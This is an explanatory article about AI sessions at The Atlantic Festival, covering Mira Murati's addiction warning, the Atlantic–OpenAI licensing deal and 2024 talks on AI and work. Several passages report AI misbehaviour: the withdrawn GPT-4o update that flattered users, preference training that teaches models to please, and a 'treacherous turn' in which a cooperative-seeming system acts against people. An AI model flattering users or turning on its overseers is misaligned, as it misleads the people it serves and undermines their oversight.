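# AI sessions at The Atlantic Festival since 2023

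## What is The Atlantic Festival, and which of its sessions were about AI?

The Atlantic Festival is a yearly event made up of interviews, panel discussions, book talks and film screenings. The Atlantic, an American magazine, runs it through its events division, AtlanticLive. In a typical session, one of the magazine's journalists interviews one guest or a small panel in front of an audience that has paid for passes. The Atlantic puts many of the sessions on YouTube, and in 2023 and 2024 it also offered virtual passes.

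AI became a regular subject in 2023, when Mira Murati, then chief technology officer of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, gave an interview at the festival. It has remained a fairly small part of the programme. AARP, the American association for older people, published a schedule for 20 September 2024 that listed fourteen sessions and screenings. Two had AI in the title, and a third included a conversation about AI and robotics. Speakers that day also included a Supreme Court justice and the head of JPMorgan Chase.

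### History and venues

The Atlantic Festival began as a conference called the Washington Ideas Forum. AtlanticLive renamed it after the magazine in 2018, for its tenth anniversary. According to Washingtonian's *The Atlantic's DC Festival Will Have a New Name* (2018), the forum had already moved away from traditional panels, and visitors could wander in and out of sessions.

In 2022 the festival moved to The Wharf, a waterfront development in southwest Washington. Candace Montgomery, the general manager of AtlanticLive, said in Washingtonian's *The Atlantic Festival Has Found a New Home at the Wharf* (2022) that the festival chose the site because The Atlantic was about to move its headquarters there.

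The Atlantic scheduled four festivals from 2023 to 2026, and only two of them were in Washington:

- 28–29 September 2023, at The Wharf, Washington
- 19–20 September 2024, at The Wharf, Washington
- 18–20 September 2025, at the Perelman Performing Arts Center, New York
- 17–19 September 2026 (dates as announced beforehand), at the Perelman Performing Arts Center, New York

The reason for the move to New York is less clear than the reason for the move to The Wharf. Briefly's *The Atlantic Festival, September 18-20 in New York City, Announces First Speakers*, a summary of the magazine's announcement, mentions the sixteen years in Washington but does not explain why the festival left. The new venue is a theatre in Lower Manhattan. In *The Atlantic Festival Will Bring Star Power to PAC NYC* (2025), the local business group Downtown Alliance expected more than 100 speakers over three days.

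Murati spoke on the Ideas Stage, the main stage, where Atlantic journalists interview politicians, executives and writers. In 2024 the magazine added an Innovation Stage for science, technology and business, and two of that year's AI sessions took place there.

### The AI sessions

A large language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are built on these models. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, though speakers define it differently.

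The table gives the AI sessions for which a programme, an announcement or a participant's own organisation supplies some detail.

| Year | Session | Speakers | Interviewer | Evidence for the session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Interview on the Ideas Stage | Mira Murati, OpenAI | Not named in the announcement | Announcement and press reports |
| 2024 | The Future of Equitable AI | Probably Tulsee Doshi, Google | Not named in the schedule | Schedule, and previews naming Doshi |
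| 2024 | The Future of AI, Robotics, and Human-Machine Interaction (part of the Progress Summit) | Rodney Brooks and Pattie Maes | Derek Thompson and Jerusalem Demsas led the summit | Programme only |
| 2024 | AI and the Future of Health Care | Not named in the schedule | Not named in the schedule | Schedule only |
| 2024 | Conversation with a Microsoft executive | Jared Spataro, Microsoft | Nicholas Thompson | Photograph from the event |
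| 2025 | The Future of AI and Humanity | Pat Pataranutaporn, MIT Media Lab | Hanna Rosin | Short account written afterwards |
| 2025 | Conversations on childhood, including AI in classrooms | Psychologists, university presidents and business figures, unnamed | Atlantic journalists, unnamed | Listing only |

Ethan Mollick, who studies AI and work at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, also spoke at the 2024 festival.

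The Atlantic (2023) announced Murati's interview on 1 August that year and listed AI regulation among the festival's themes. Doshi's place in the table is less certain because it is inferred. AtlanticLIVE's *The Atlantic Festival agenda available now* (2024) introduced Doshi as a head of product for responsible AI at Google, and Wharf Life DC, a neighbourhood publication, expected a talk on the ethics and future of AI. The session on AARP's schedule that best fits that subject is "The Future of Equitable AI", but the schedule doesn't name its speaker.

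The panel with Brooks and Maes appears in MIT Media Lab's *Pattie Maes at The Atlantic Festival*. Brooks is a roboticist, and Maes directs a research group there that studies how people interact with machines. Their conversation was part of the Progress Summit, a longer session that also covered quantum computing, social media and the future of cities.

None of the programmes lists running times. On AARP's schedule, "The Future of Equitable AI" started at 1:00 on the Innovation Stage and the Progress Summit followed there at 2:30, so the earlier session probably lasted less than an hour and a half.

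Only a recording or transcript is a good check on what a speaker said, and most of the evidence in the table is neither. The table has only programmes and listings for the Brooks and Maes panel, the session on health care and the conversations about childhood. These show that The Atlantic planned the sessions, and in one case who was due to speak, but not what anyone said. Outgoing's events listing, *The Atlantic Festival 2025*, is the least detailed, since it describes the kinds of guest without naming any.

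There is evidence from after the event for three other sessions. Reporters covered Murati's interview. Microsoft published a photograph of Spataro on stage with Nicholas Thompson, The Atlantic's chief executive. (Derek Thompson, the staff writer who led the Progress Summit with Demsas, is a different person.) MIT Media Lab's *The Atlantic Festival 2025* (2025) describes the subject of Pataranutaporn's conversation with Rosin in one sentence.

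Downtown Alliance's early notice for the 2026 festival, *The Atlantic Festival Returns to PAC NYC in September* (2026), listed technology among the subjects, alongside politics, culture, business and health, but named no session on AI.

### Who pays, and what they get

The festival gets income from ticket sales and from underwriters, which are companies or foundations that pay to support it. Some underwriters also produce a session of their own. In an editorial session, the magazine's staff choose the subject and the guest, and one of its journalists asks the questions. In an underwritten session, the underwriter produces or co-produces the conversation, so it influences what the audience hears.

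The Progress Summit in 2024 included both editorial and underwriter-produced conversations. Staff writers Derek Thompson and Demsas led the editorial ones, including the one on AI and robotics. The same session included a conversation that the programme described as "produced by our underwriter Calm", a company known for its meditation app. Calm's chief executive, David Ko, discussed mental health and digital tools with Nicholas Thompson, who is from the magazine's business side.

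Spataro's conversation had a similar pairing, with a company executive as guest and The Atlantic's chief executive, Nicholas Thompson, as interviewer. It is reasonable to ask whether Microsoft paid for the session, but the pairing does not prove that it did. A chief executive can interview a guest without a sponsor, and Thompson was editor in chief of the technology magazine Wired before taking the job.

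The Atlantic published its full list of underwriters for 2023, in three levels:

- **Presenting:** Leaps by Bayer, Pfizer and Southern Company
- **Supporting:** Allstate
- **Contributing:** four health organisations (Eli Lilly, Genentech, City of Hope and the insurers' association AHIP), along with the MacArthur Foundation, Boston Consulting Group, Visit Seattle and Barbour

Many of the listed underwriters are in health care or pharmaceuticals. None of them develops large language models, so OpenAI was not an underwriter the year Murati spoke.

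The 2024 programme identifies Calm as an underwriter. Eli Lilly was very probably another, since its name was in the title of a session on Alzheimer's disease ("Eli Lilly and Company Presents"). There were probably others, because the festival again had three levels of underwriter. The notices from Briefly for 2025 and the Downtown Alliance for 2026 name no underwriters, so they don't show whether an AI company has supported the festival since it moved to New York.

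### The agreement with OpenAI

The Atlantic has a documented commercial tie to OpenAI through the magazine rather than the festival. The two companies announced what they called a content and product partnership on 29 May 2024, eight months after Murati's interview.

Under the joint statement published by The Atlantic (2024), the magazine's articles would become discoverable in ChatGPT and other OpenAI products, and answers that drew on them would include attribution and a link. The Atlantic's product team would have privileged access to OpenAI's technology, give feedback on how news appeared in OpenAI's products, and try out the technology on an experimental site called Atlantic Labs. In a parenthesis, the magazine said that its editorial team would have no part in Labs and that the magazine was not using AI to create its journalism. OpenAI's *A content and product partnership with The Atlantic*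 (2024) is the same statement without that parenthesis.

Neither version mentions training, but on the day of the announcement, Axios' *The Atlantic, Vox Media ink licensing, product deals with OpenAI* (2024) reported that OpenAI had licensed the magazine's archive to train its models, under an agreement lasting several years. The companies did not disclose the price.

Nicholas Thompson gave a fuller account in July, in an interview for the podcast Decoder, The Verge's *Why The Atlantic signed a deal with OpenAI* (2024). By this account the agreement had four parts:

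- OpenAI could train its models on Atlantic stories for two years, with some limits on what the models could output.
- The Atlantic received credits for using OpenAI's technology in its own tools.
- OpenAI could include the magazine in a search product that it had said it would build.
- The two companies kept a line open for fixing problems, such as the way ChatGPT linked to news sites.

OpenAI would have to destroy its copy of the data when the two-year deal ended. It could train models on the archive during those two years, but would need another deal to train later models on it. Thompson wanted the destruction clause partly to give The Atlantic more leverage in the next negotiation. Thompson said the payment was material to the magazine's revenue in 2024 and 2025, but that nobody should count on it for 2026. The two years, counted from the announcement, ended in May 2026.

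Thompson defended signing a deal by comparing it with going to court. The New York Times was already suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and The Atlantic had considered suing too. Nilay Patel, the interviewer and a former copyright lawyer, thought the legal question had about an even chance of going either way. Thompson expected every publisher to get much more money if the Times won, and much less if it lost. A deal brought in revenue before the court ruled, along with a possible source of readers and some influence over how AI products present news.

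Thompson also believed that the deal would help the Times. When American courts decide whether a use of copyrighted work is fair, one factor they weigh is its effect on the market for the original. A publisher's sale of training rights can help show that a market for those rights exists. Thompson conceded that many other factors would matter more in the case.

The joint statement does not mention the festival, its speakers or its subjects, and Thompson said the deal would not affect the magazine's stories. But the 2024 and 2025 festivals both fell within the deal's two-year term, when the magazine was doing business with one of the companies most often discussed in debates about AI.

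The magazine's own staff raised the sharpest objections. Its technology editor, Damon Beres, published *A Devil's Bargain With OpenAI* in The Atlantic on the day of the announcement. GZERO Media reported that Beres compared such deals to those publishers had made with Facebook and other social media companies a decade earlier, before the platforms changed course. Days before the announcement, The Atlantic had also run an opinion piece by Jessica Lessin, founder of the news site The Information, who argued that publishers making these deals were excusing theft.

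The union's first complaint was about secrecy. In NewsGuild of New York's *The Atlantic Union alarmed, demands answers after licensing, product deal with OpenAI* (2024), issued the next day, members objected that they had learned of the agreement largely from outside sources and that both companies had refused to answer questions about its terms. They asked management to show staff the terms and hold a meeting for everyone. They also pointed out that OpenAI had already trained on news articles without permission. Thompson agreed that it had, and gave that as a reason publishers should be paid.

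By August the dispute had become part of contract negotiations. Nearly 60 journalists signed a letter to Thompson and the editor in chief, Jeffrey Goldberg. The union presented it at a bargaining session on 1 August, the day AtlanticLive sent out the full agenda for that year's festival. According to NewsGuild of New York's *We must have a voice in how AI affects our work* (2024), the signatories accepted that AI might have a place at the magazine but wanted the contract to protect their jobs and their journalism. The union complained that Thompson discussed the deal freely with reporters but refused to give staff the details. Futurism reported that the letter also raised concerns about OpenAI's conduct as a company and ChatGPT's tendency to make things up.

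## What did OpenAI's Mira Murati say in 2023, and how was it reported?

Mira Murati warned at the 2023 festival that developers could design AI systems badly, and that such systems could become "extremely addictive". People might then "sort of become enslaved to them". Several outlets repeated the words "addictive" and "enslaved", and by December at least one headline had left out the condition about bad design.

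Murati was well placed to comment on design. Robison and Lev-Ram wrote in *Who is Mira Murati?* (2023), a profile and interview for Fortune, that she managed both ChatGPT and DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator. ChatGPT was ten months old and had passed 100 million monthly users within its first two months.

### The interview

The Atlantic published the 29-minute interview as "OpenAI CTO Mira Murati on Chatbots and Artificial General Intelligence". Sources usually date it to 29 September 2023, the second day of the festival, although a preview, Air Mail's *The Atlantic Festival* (2023), listed AI among the first day's subjects.

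The Atlantic's announcements do not name the interviewer, who may not have been from the magazine. One of them, reprinted by Premier Guide Miami as *The Atlantic Announces Hillary Rodham Clinton and New Speakers* (2023), said CBS News journalists would moderate some of the conversations.

Murati also spoke at a dinner in Washington on 28 September, which the Meridian International Center, a diplomacy organisation, held with OpenAI for staff from more than 15 of the city's think tanks. She discussed OpenAI's work and its commitment to AI that benefits everyone, according to Meridian's *The Road to Responsible AI*.

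The recording's title shows that the festival interview covered chatbots and AGI. Regulation probably came up too, since it was one of the festival's themes. But the press quoted Murati almost entirely on addiction and risk, so readers can't learn much from the coverage about the rest of the half hour, including the order of the questions.

Some of the other guests that year had reasons to talk about AI. Will Hurd, then a Republican presidential candidate, had sat on OpenAI's board. Antony Blinken was secretary of state, and Spencer Cox was governor of Utah. The announcements listed no AI topic for these three, and listed Hillary Clinton's subject as existential threats to democracy. Any of the four may have mentioned AI, but nothing in the announcements or the coverage of Murati's session suggests that they discussed it at length.

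### The warning about design

The Blaze's *AI could become 'extremely addictive' and 'enslave' people* quotes the interview most fully, though it took the central quotation from the Epoch Times. Both are right-leaning American outlets.

Murati's argument started from the systems' growing capability. CryptoPolitan's *Open AI Executive Highlights Risks of AI Addiction and Human Subjugation* (2023) paraphrased this as AI getting better at understanding what users like. That understanding makes an assistant more useful, but it could also make it harder to stop using. Murati called this "the other side" of greater capability and described it as "the possibility that we design them in the wrong way", which would lead to addiction and, through addiction, to enslavement.

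Murati then said that developers cannot know beforehand what effects a system will have. The Blaze quoted her as saying, "We really don't know out of the box." She said developers have to find out by exploring, and that there is "a significant risk" of building something that does not improve people's lives. She described the resulting decision as a trade-off between a technology's real-world value and how far its makers reduce the risks.

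Murati's remark about enslavement was conditional and loosely worded. She said "sort of" and was talking about people who cannot stop using a product. A reader who saw only the word "enslaved" might have mistaken the remark for a prediction that machines would take control.

The argument has weaknesses even when read in full. If developers learn a system's effects only by releasing it, the first users bear the harm. Someone must also decide how much harm is acceptable in a trade-off, and in the quoted remarks Murati did not say who that should be or which design choices would be wrong. Murati's wording implies that addictiveness is a mistake, but a company that earns money from frequent use may have a reason to make its product hard to leave. In that case, better knowledge of the effects would not be enough to prevent the harm.

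### From the stage to the headlines

The Blaze kept the condition in both the second half of its headline, which referred to the risks of poor programming, and its opening sentence, which said that improperly programmed AI could "in a sense" enslave humanity. But the headline described AI as the thing that might "enslave" people, whereas Murati had talked about people becoming enslaved to a product.

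The Blaze's article also includes a remark Murati made outside the festival. She explained reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people judge a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer, and said OpenAI had used it to align its systems with human values. The Blaze attributed the remark to "a recent sit-down interview", but a reader could easily mistake it for part of the festival conversation.

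CryptoPolitan, a cryptocurrency news site, published its report on 1 October. It replaced Murati's reference to addiction with "human subjugation" and described AI as a shackle, but it kept a version of her condition, saying the danger would come if developers were not cautious. It also used material from an interview Murati had given to TIME earlier in the year, and acknowledged this.

Its least reliable passage is about jobs. According to CryptoPolitan, Murati cited a Goldman Sachs study and warned of up to 300 million job losses. The article gives no quotation for this, and the other reports of the interview do not mention it. The figure itself is also wrong in this form, because Goldman Sachs had estimated how many jobs were exposed to automation, not how many would disappear. Murati may have discussed employment at the festival, but this article is weak evidence for it. (Goldman Sachs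 was an underwriter of the festival. Its name is missing from the August list but appears in the later announcement that Premier Guide Miami reprinted. Nothing connects that support to the figure.)

By December the story had reached a computer security trade magazine, which published *Open AI Exec Warns AI is “Extremely Addictive,” Humanity Could Become “Enslaved”* (2023) by Mattapalli and Kalahasty, the two founders of a start-up called Vytal.ai. In the headline, Murati warns that AI is addictive now, with no mention of design. The article does include her phrase "in the wrong way", but it quotes only fragments and refers to "a recent interview" without naming the festival, so readers would not have known where to check her words.

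Mattapalli and Kalahasty then gave their own account of how AI addiction works, citing shopping sites that learn what a customer will spend money on, streaming services that keep viewers watching one kind of programme, and games that adjust their difficulty to hold a player's attention. These are reasonable examples of what Murati may have had in mind, but she did not give them herself.

It is unclear whether any large news organisation reported the remarks at the time. Fortune's long interview with Murati, published on 5 October, does not mention addiction.

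### The Fortune interview

The Fortune interview covers several subjects that the festival reports left out. Murati showed Robison and Lev-Ram a new ChatGPT feature by asking the app aloud for something interesting, and it answered that honey never spoils. OpenAI was adding voice and images to ChatGPT, and Murati said the aim was to let people interact with the technology "in a way that's very natural". She saw this as part of the route to AGI, because a model would need a robust understanding of the world through text, images and sound.

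At the festival, Murati had described the danger of systems that people find too compelling. In Fortune, she presented as progress the features that would make ChatGPT more pleasant to talk to. The two positions are compatible, because a conversation can be natural without being addictive. But a developer who holds both needs a way to tell when a product has become addictive, and Murati did not offer one.

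Murati did describe a procedure for other harms. OpenAI tested a prototype internally, then gave it to red-teamers, experts who look for ways to misuse a system. It added restrictions based on what they found and checked that these had not made the product useless or frustrating. DALL-E 3, for example, refused some requests for faces with characteristics that OpenAI classed as sensitive. Murati expected such rules to be strict at first and to loosen as the company learned more. The procedure is a practical example of the festival's trade-off. It works best for harms that an expert can produce in a test, and a habit that forms over months of use is much harder to find that way.

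Murati said the downside of competition between AI companies was "a race to the bottom on safety", but thought OpenAI had the right incentives to resist it. Murati thought it was harder to predict what new capabilities would emerge. Asked about regulation, Murati said the most important thing for now was that people understand AI. Later, AI built into infrastructure such as the electricity supply would need a legal framework, and models with dangerous capabilities would need rules. Those capabilities included the potential for a "treacherous turn", in which a system that had seemed cooperative acts against people. Murati compared the political importance of AI to that of nuclear weapons.

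Murati also said there was a small chance that AI would end civilisation. OpenAI had a team called Superalignment working on how to keep advanced systems acting in line with human values. Her claim about civilisation was far more serious than her festival remark about addiction, and she didn't make it conditional on how AI was designed, but the festival remark led to the headlines about enslavement.

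Murati said OpenAI was working with publishers on copyright but did not have a solution. The Atlantic signed its own agreement with the company the following May.

### Leaving OpenAI

Murati's confidence in how OpenAI was organised was severely tested six weeks after the Fortune interview appeared. On 17 November 2023, the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and put Murati in charge, as Mollman reported in *Mira Murati is suddenly in charge at OpenAI as interim CEO* (2023). Altman returned as chief executive within a week.

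Murati left OpenAI in September 2024, within a year of the Fortune interview. Two senior researchers left at the same time, and Altman said that the three had decided independently and amicably. Axios noted that Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led the Superalignment team that Murati had pointed to as a safeguard, had left earlier that year.

Murati went on to found Thinking Machines Lab, which develops its own large AI models.

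### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A later episode at OpenAI is a fair test of the festival warning because it involved a design fault rather than misuse by an outsider. In April 2025 the company withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. That August, OpenAI admitted that the model was "too agreeable" and sometimes gave pleasant answers instead of useful ones, as quoted in AI Magazine (2025).

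This case supports Murati's point about not knowing in advance. OpenAI had ways of testing its models, but it still released the update and had to withdraw it once people were using it. The method Murati praised in the other interview quoted by The Blaze also has a known weakness of this kind. People often prefer answers that agree with them, so a model trained on their preferences can learn to please them when it should correct them.

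The episode supports the part about addiction much less. Flattery may bring people back to a chatbot, but OpenAI withdrew the update because of how the model answered, which does not show that anyone became dependent on it. The company's quick reversal of one fault also does not show that developers will reverse others, especially faults that make a product more popular.

OpenAI later expressed the same worry publicly. In August 2025 Altman wrote about the addictive properties of ChatGPT, according to Salon's *OpenAI’s Altman admits the way people might use ChatGPT makes him “uneasy”* (2025). Two months later the company launched Sora, a social media app for AI-generated video, and listed addiction among its concerns about the app, as O'Brien reported in *OpenAI says it’s worried about ‘doomscrolling, addiction, isolation, and … sloptimized feeds’* (2025). Researchers had also begun to study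 how extended chatbot use affects people. Platformer's *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis* covered work on this by a group from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. These statements show that others shared Murati's concern, but they don't measure how common addiction is.

### Murati's views in 2026

Murati said little in public for about 18 months after leaving OpenAI, then gave an interview to Emily Chang of Bloomberg in San Francisco on 4 June 2026. A transcript of much of it appears in CEOInterviews' *Thinking Machines’ Murati on AI’s Next Chapter* (2026).

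Murati's comments changed most clearly on governance. In 2023 she expressed confidence in OpenAI's incentives, but in 2026 she said that decisions about AI should not depend on one person and that there should be checks and balances, because even well-intentioned people can misjudge the consequences of a decision. Dina made this the main news of the interview in *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product* (2026).

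The crisis of November 2023 is an obvious reason for the change. Murati stood by the feedback about Altman that the board had asked for, but said the company would quite likely have "imploded" without her later efforts to stabilise it. In hindsight, she would have asked more about the board's transition plan, which turned out not to exist. Chang quoted less favourable testimony from Helen Toner, a board member at the time, who said Murati had waited to see which way the wind would blow without realising that "she was the wind".

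Murati's other views had changed little. Murati still thought that developers learn what a system does by putting it into use, and now added that people should be able to judge AI without relying on an authority to declare it safe. *Mira Murati steps back into the spotlight, carefully* (2026) reported that Murati also rejected the idea that either a dystopia or a utopia was inevitable. In 2023 Murati had told Fortune that both were possible.

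Thinking Machines Lab's "interaction models" try to put some of this into practice. Most chatbots take turns with the user and notice nothing while preparing an answer. An interaction model takes in sound, text and video continuously, in 200-millisecond pieces, so a person can interrupt it or talk over it. Murati argued that this gives people more control over what the system does, and wanted to keep humans involved "for as long as we can", in a passage quoted in CEOInterviews' *Mira Murati on AI safety*. Continuous input also makes talking to the system much more like talking to a person. The 2023 warning applies to such a product as much as to ChatGPT, and the design will determine whether closer interaction gives users more control or makes them more dependent.

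In July 2026 the company released Inkling, its first open-weights model, so anyone can download and modify it. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) describes the company's mission as building AI that "extends human will and judgment". Open weights fit Murati's case for sharing knowledge and tools, but they make it harder to withdraw a flawed model. OpenAI could withdraw the GPT-4o update because the model ran on computers it controlled. Thinking Machines Lab can publish a better version of Inkling, but it can't recall copies people have already downloaded.

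## What did the 2024 speakers claim about work, persuasion and responsible AI?

The AI sessions at the 2024 festival dealt mainly with work. Jared Spataro, who led marketing for Microsoft's workplace AI products, said firms would have to rebuild themselves around AI or lose to competitors that did. Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School talked about what AI does for individual workers. Nicholas Thompson, The Atlantic's chief executive, gave a short talk on chatbots and conspiracy theories.

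All three probably spoke in one block on the Innovation Stage on 19 September, listed in AARP's schedule as "Moving Forward: Building a Better Future". Pete Buttigieg, then secretary of transportation, appeared with them. *Pete Buttigieg and Others on the Future of Mobility, Work, and AI* is a machine-generated summary of the event, so it is weak evidence of exact wording or who made which point. It attributes no remark about AI to Buttigieg, who discussed infrastructure projects, building costs and airline fees with Jerusalem Demsas.

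These sessions got little outside coverage, much less than Murati's interview. Microsoft wrote up Spataro's conversation itself. Mollick spoke with Ross Andersen, a staff writer who had profiled OpenAI's Sam Altman for the magazine. A third-party page lists 2,528 views for The Atlantic's video of their interview, *AI and the Future of Work* (2024).

### Microsoft and the "AI-native" firm

Microsoft afterwards described Spataro's conversation with Thompson as "an underwriter session produced by Microsoft". AARP's listing of the schedule names the companies behind several other sessions that day, including Goldman Sachs, Eli Lilly and the Cigna Group, but gives no underwriter for Spataro's session, "Moving Forward". Someone choosing sessions from that listing could have taken it for an ordinary interview.

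Spataro's team spent months talking to the leaders of start-ups in marketing, health care, law and other industries. He called these firms AI-native because they were "using AI at the core of everything they do", and thought they showed how work in general would change. He predicted that other companies would either become AI-native or be "beaten by one".

One of the start-ups used AI to read contracts and other documents and answer people's legal questions for free, then refer them to a lawyer if they needed one. Spataro called this "offence" because the firm was offering customers something new, and he called using AI to cut costs "defence".

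Thompson asked what guardrails a company should set up when it was just starting. Spataro recommended a small pilot with human oversight and corrections along the way. But he was impatient with companies still working on their business case, because he saw AI as "a step function change" rather than an incremental improvement. His two pieces of advice are hard to reconcile, because a company runs a pilot to find out whether a technology is worth adopting, and he was already assuming that AI is.

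The evidence for the warning was thin. Interviews with start-ups that use AI heavily can show how they work, but not whether they do better than similar firms that use it less. The interviews also could not include start-ups that had already failed. Microsoft sells AI tools to the companies Spataro was warning.

Later surveys suggest a slower change. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of their firms used AI, and younger, more productive firms were more likely to use it, which fits Spataro's picture. But more than 80% of firms reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard compared chatbot use with payroll records for workers in Denmark and found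 effects on earnings and hours close to zero. Neither result refutes Spataro, since reorganising a firm takes years and the tools have improved a lot.

Thompson guessed that coders' jobs were changing most. Spataro agreed but added managers, who he said would soon be managing AI systems as well as people. He said that people with managerial experience do best with AI because they know how to break up a task, assign the parts and judge the results.

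Weidmann, Xu and Deming tested something close to this in *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents* (2025). They had people lead teams of AI agents and, separately, teams of humans. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.81, so people who led one kind of team well usually led the other well too. But the experiment measured skill rather than the experience Spataro was talking about, and someone who has never held a management job may do just as well.

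Spataro's advice on what to expect from AI has become outdated faster. He told the audience to expect "a fantastic first draft" and said anyone who wanted a finished product would be disappointed. That was sensible in 2024, but AI agents can now write and test whole programs with little help.

### Employees who hide their use of AI

The summary of the recording also mentions employees who use AI in secret, but doesn't name the speaker who raised the subject. It was probably Mollick, who often talked about it. In a talk covered by Innovation Leader, he called it the "secret cyborg" problem and said that people were using AI even in organisations that had banned it. His example was a bank executive who relied on ChatGPT for writing. IT Revolution's *Q&A with Dr. Ethan Mollick* (2024) also covers the concern that employees invent uses for AI and hide them from their employers.

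Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence* (2024) gives several reasons why employees hide their use of AI. Some are breaking a rule. Others expect colleagues to think less of work done with AI's help. An employee who reveals that AI does half the job may also give the employer a reason to cut that job. The secrecy hurts employers too, because they can't check what confidential material staff paste into chatbots, and good techniques don't spread.

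Survey evidence supports Mollick on this. Microsoft and LinkedIn surveyed 31,000 people in 31 countries for the *2024 Work Trend Index*, published four months before the festival. Among those who used AI at work, 78% had brought in their own tools, and 52% were reluctant to admit using it for their most important tasks. A year later, Gillespie and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, and 57% of employees said they had hidden their use of AI and presented its work as their own. People who hide their AI use from an employer may also hide it from a surveyor, so the true figures could be higher.

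### The experiment with consultants

The summary of the recording also mentions a 40% improvement in quality and a 26% gain in efficiency for knowledge workers who used AI, again without naming the speaker. These figures almost certainly come from a 2023 experiment that Mollick helped run with Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy. Mollick told the BCG Henderson Institute, the firm's research arm, that workers with access to GPT-4 had finished 26% faster and done 12.5% more work. He compared this with steam power, which he said had improved performance in early nineteenth-century factories by 18 to 22%.

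Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues (2023) published the experiment as *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. Each of the 758 BCG consultants first did a task without AI, which provided a baseline for that person's skill. The researchers then randomly assigned the consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some training in writing prompts.

About half the consultants worked on a task that the researchers expected GPT-4 to do well. They had to invent a shoe for a neglected market and take it through 18 steps, including naming it, choosing its customers and writing a press release. The others worked on a problem that the researchers had designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. They had to identify which of a company's brands had the most potential, using spreadsheets and notes from staff interviews. The notes included details that changed the answer suggested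 by the spreadsheets.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Shoe task: steps completed | 12.2% more with GPT-4 |
| Shoe task: speed | 25.1% faster with GPT-4 |
| Shoe task: quality | More than 40% higher with GPT-4 |
| Shoe task: consultants with below-average baseline scores | Improved by 43% on their own baseline |
| Shoe task: consultants with above-average baseline scores | Improved by 17% on their own baseline |
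| Brand problem: correct answers without AI | About 84% |
| Brand problem: correct answers with GPT-4 | About 70% |
| Brand problem: correct answers with GPT-4 and training | About 60% |

Mollick's figures are close to the published ones, but the comparison with steam power overstates AI's effect. Steam changed the output of whole factories. The experiment measured timed exercises, which leave out much of a consultant's job, and the gains came from the exercise that suited GPT-4.

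Spataro described AI as "usefully wrong", meaning that it makes mistakes but a person can check its work and still benefit. In the experiment's brand problem, however, trained professionals had the evidence in front of them and many still accepted the wrong answer. Graders also rated the recommendations of consultants who had used GPT-4 more highly, even when the answer was wrong. Human review is a weak safeguard if the AI's mistakes are well written. Newer models would handle this problem better than GPT-4, but users still have to work out which tasks a model gets wrong.

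### Do high performers gain most?

According to the summary of the recording, Mollick said that people who were already high performers were more likely to thrive with AI. His own experiment found nearly the opposite on the shoe task, where the weaker consultants improved by more than twice as much as the stronger ones. The summary may have simplified what he said, or he may have been talking about careers over several years, which a short experiment can't measure.

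Findings from customer service are consistent with the consultants experiment. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied more than 5,000 support agents whose employer gave them an AI assistant that suggested replies. The agents resolved about 15% more problems an hour on average. Novices gained far more, while the most experienced agents gained little speed and lost a little quality. The assistant's suggestions were based on the methods of the company's best agents, so beginners could learn from them but experts had little to learn.

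The pattern can reverse when people have to decide for themselves what to ask and which advice to follow. Otis and colleagues gave small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser (*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, 2024). It had no effect on average, but owners whose businesses had been doing well improved their results by about 15%, while those who had been struggling did about 8% worse. The struggling owners tended to ask about harder problems. This study is the best support for the claim attributed to Mollick.

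Expertise doesn't guarantee a gain either. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), the evaluation organisation METR reported on 16 experienced programmers who did 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them about 20% faster. When METR repeated the study with newer tools, it thought programmers were probably now working faster with AI. But it explained in February 2026 that it could not measure the difference reliably, because many programmers did not want to do tasks without AI.

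Weaker workers gain most from AI when the task is well defined and the AI is good at it, but stronger workers can gain more when the work depends on choosing the right question and rejecting bad advice.

Workers who do a task better with AI may not do better in the job market. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used American payroll records to track employment in the occupations most exposed to AI. Employment among workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations, but had held up among older workers. Beginners may get the most help from AI and still have the most trouble finding work, because an employer can use the same AI instead of hiring them.

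### Chatbots and conspiracy theories

Thompson's talk was about *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI* (2024), a paper by Costello, Pennycook and Rand that had appeared in Science six days earlier. Many psychologists had thought that people believe conspiracy theories because the theories meet needs, such as certainty, and that evidence would therefore do little to change their minds. Costello, Pennycook and Rand suspected that earlier attempts to persuade believers had failed because the evidence was too general.

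The researchers recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each person described the theory, explained why they found it convincing and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against their reasons in a three-round conversation that took about eight minutes. A control group instead talked to the model about an unrelated topic.

Belief in the chosen theory fell by about 20% on average, and about a quarter of the believers ended up below the midpoint of the scale. The effect was just as large two months later. Belief in conspiracy theories that the conversation had not covered also weakened. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and judged 127 true, one misleading and none false.

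The effect was large and lasting given that the argument took only a few minutes, though most participants kept some of their belief. They had also agreed to take part in a study, and someone who distrusts AI companies may never begin such a conversation.

According to *Pete Buttigieg and Others on the Future of Mobility, Work, and AI*, Thompson's segment presented the research as a possible benefit to democratic debate, alongside the concern that people could misuse AI for misinformation. (OpenAI, which makes GPT-4, had been The Atlantic's business partner since May, but the researchers were academics with no part in that agreement.)

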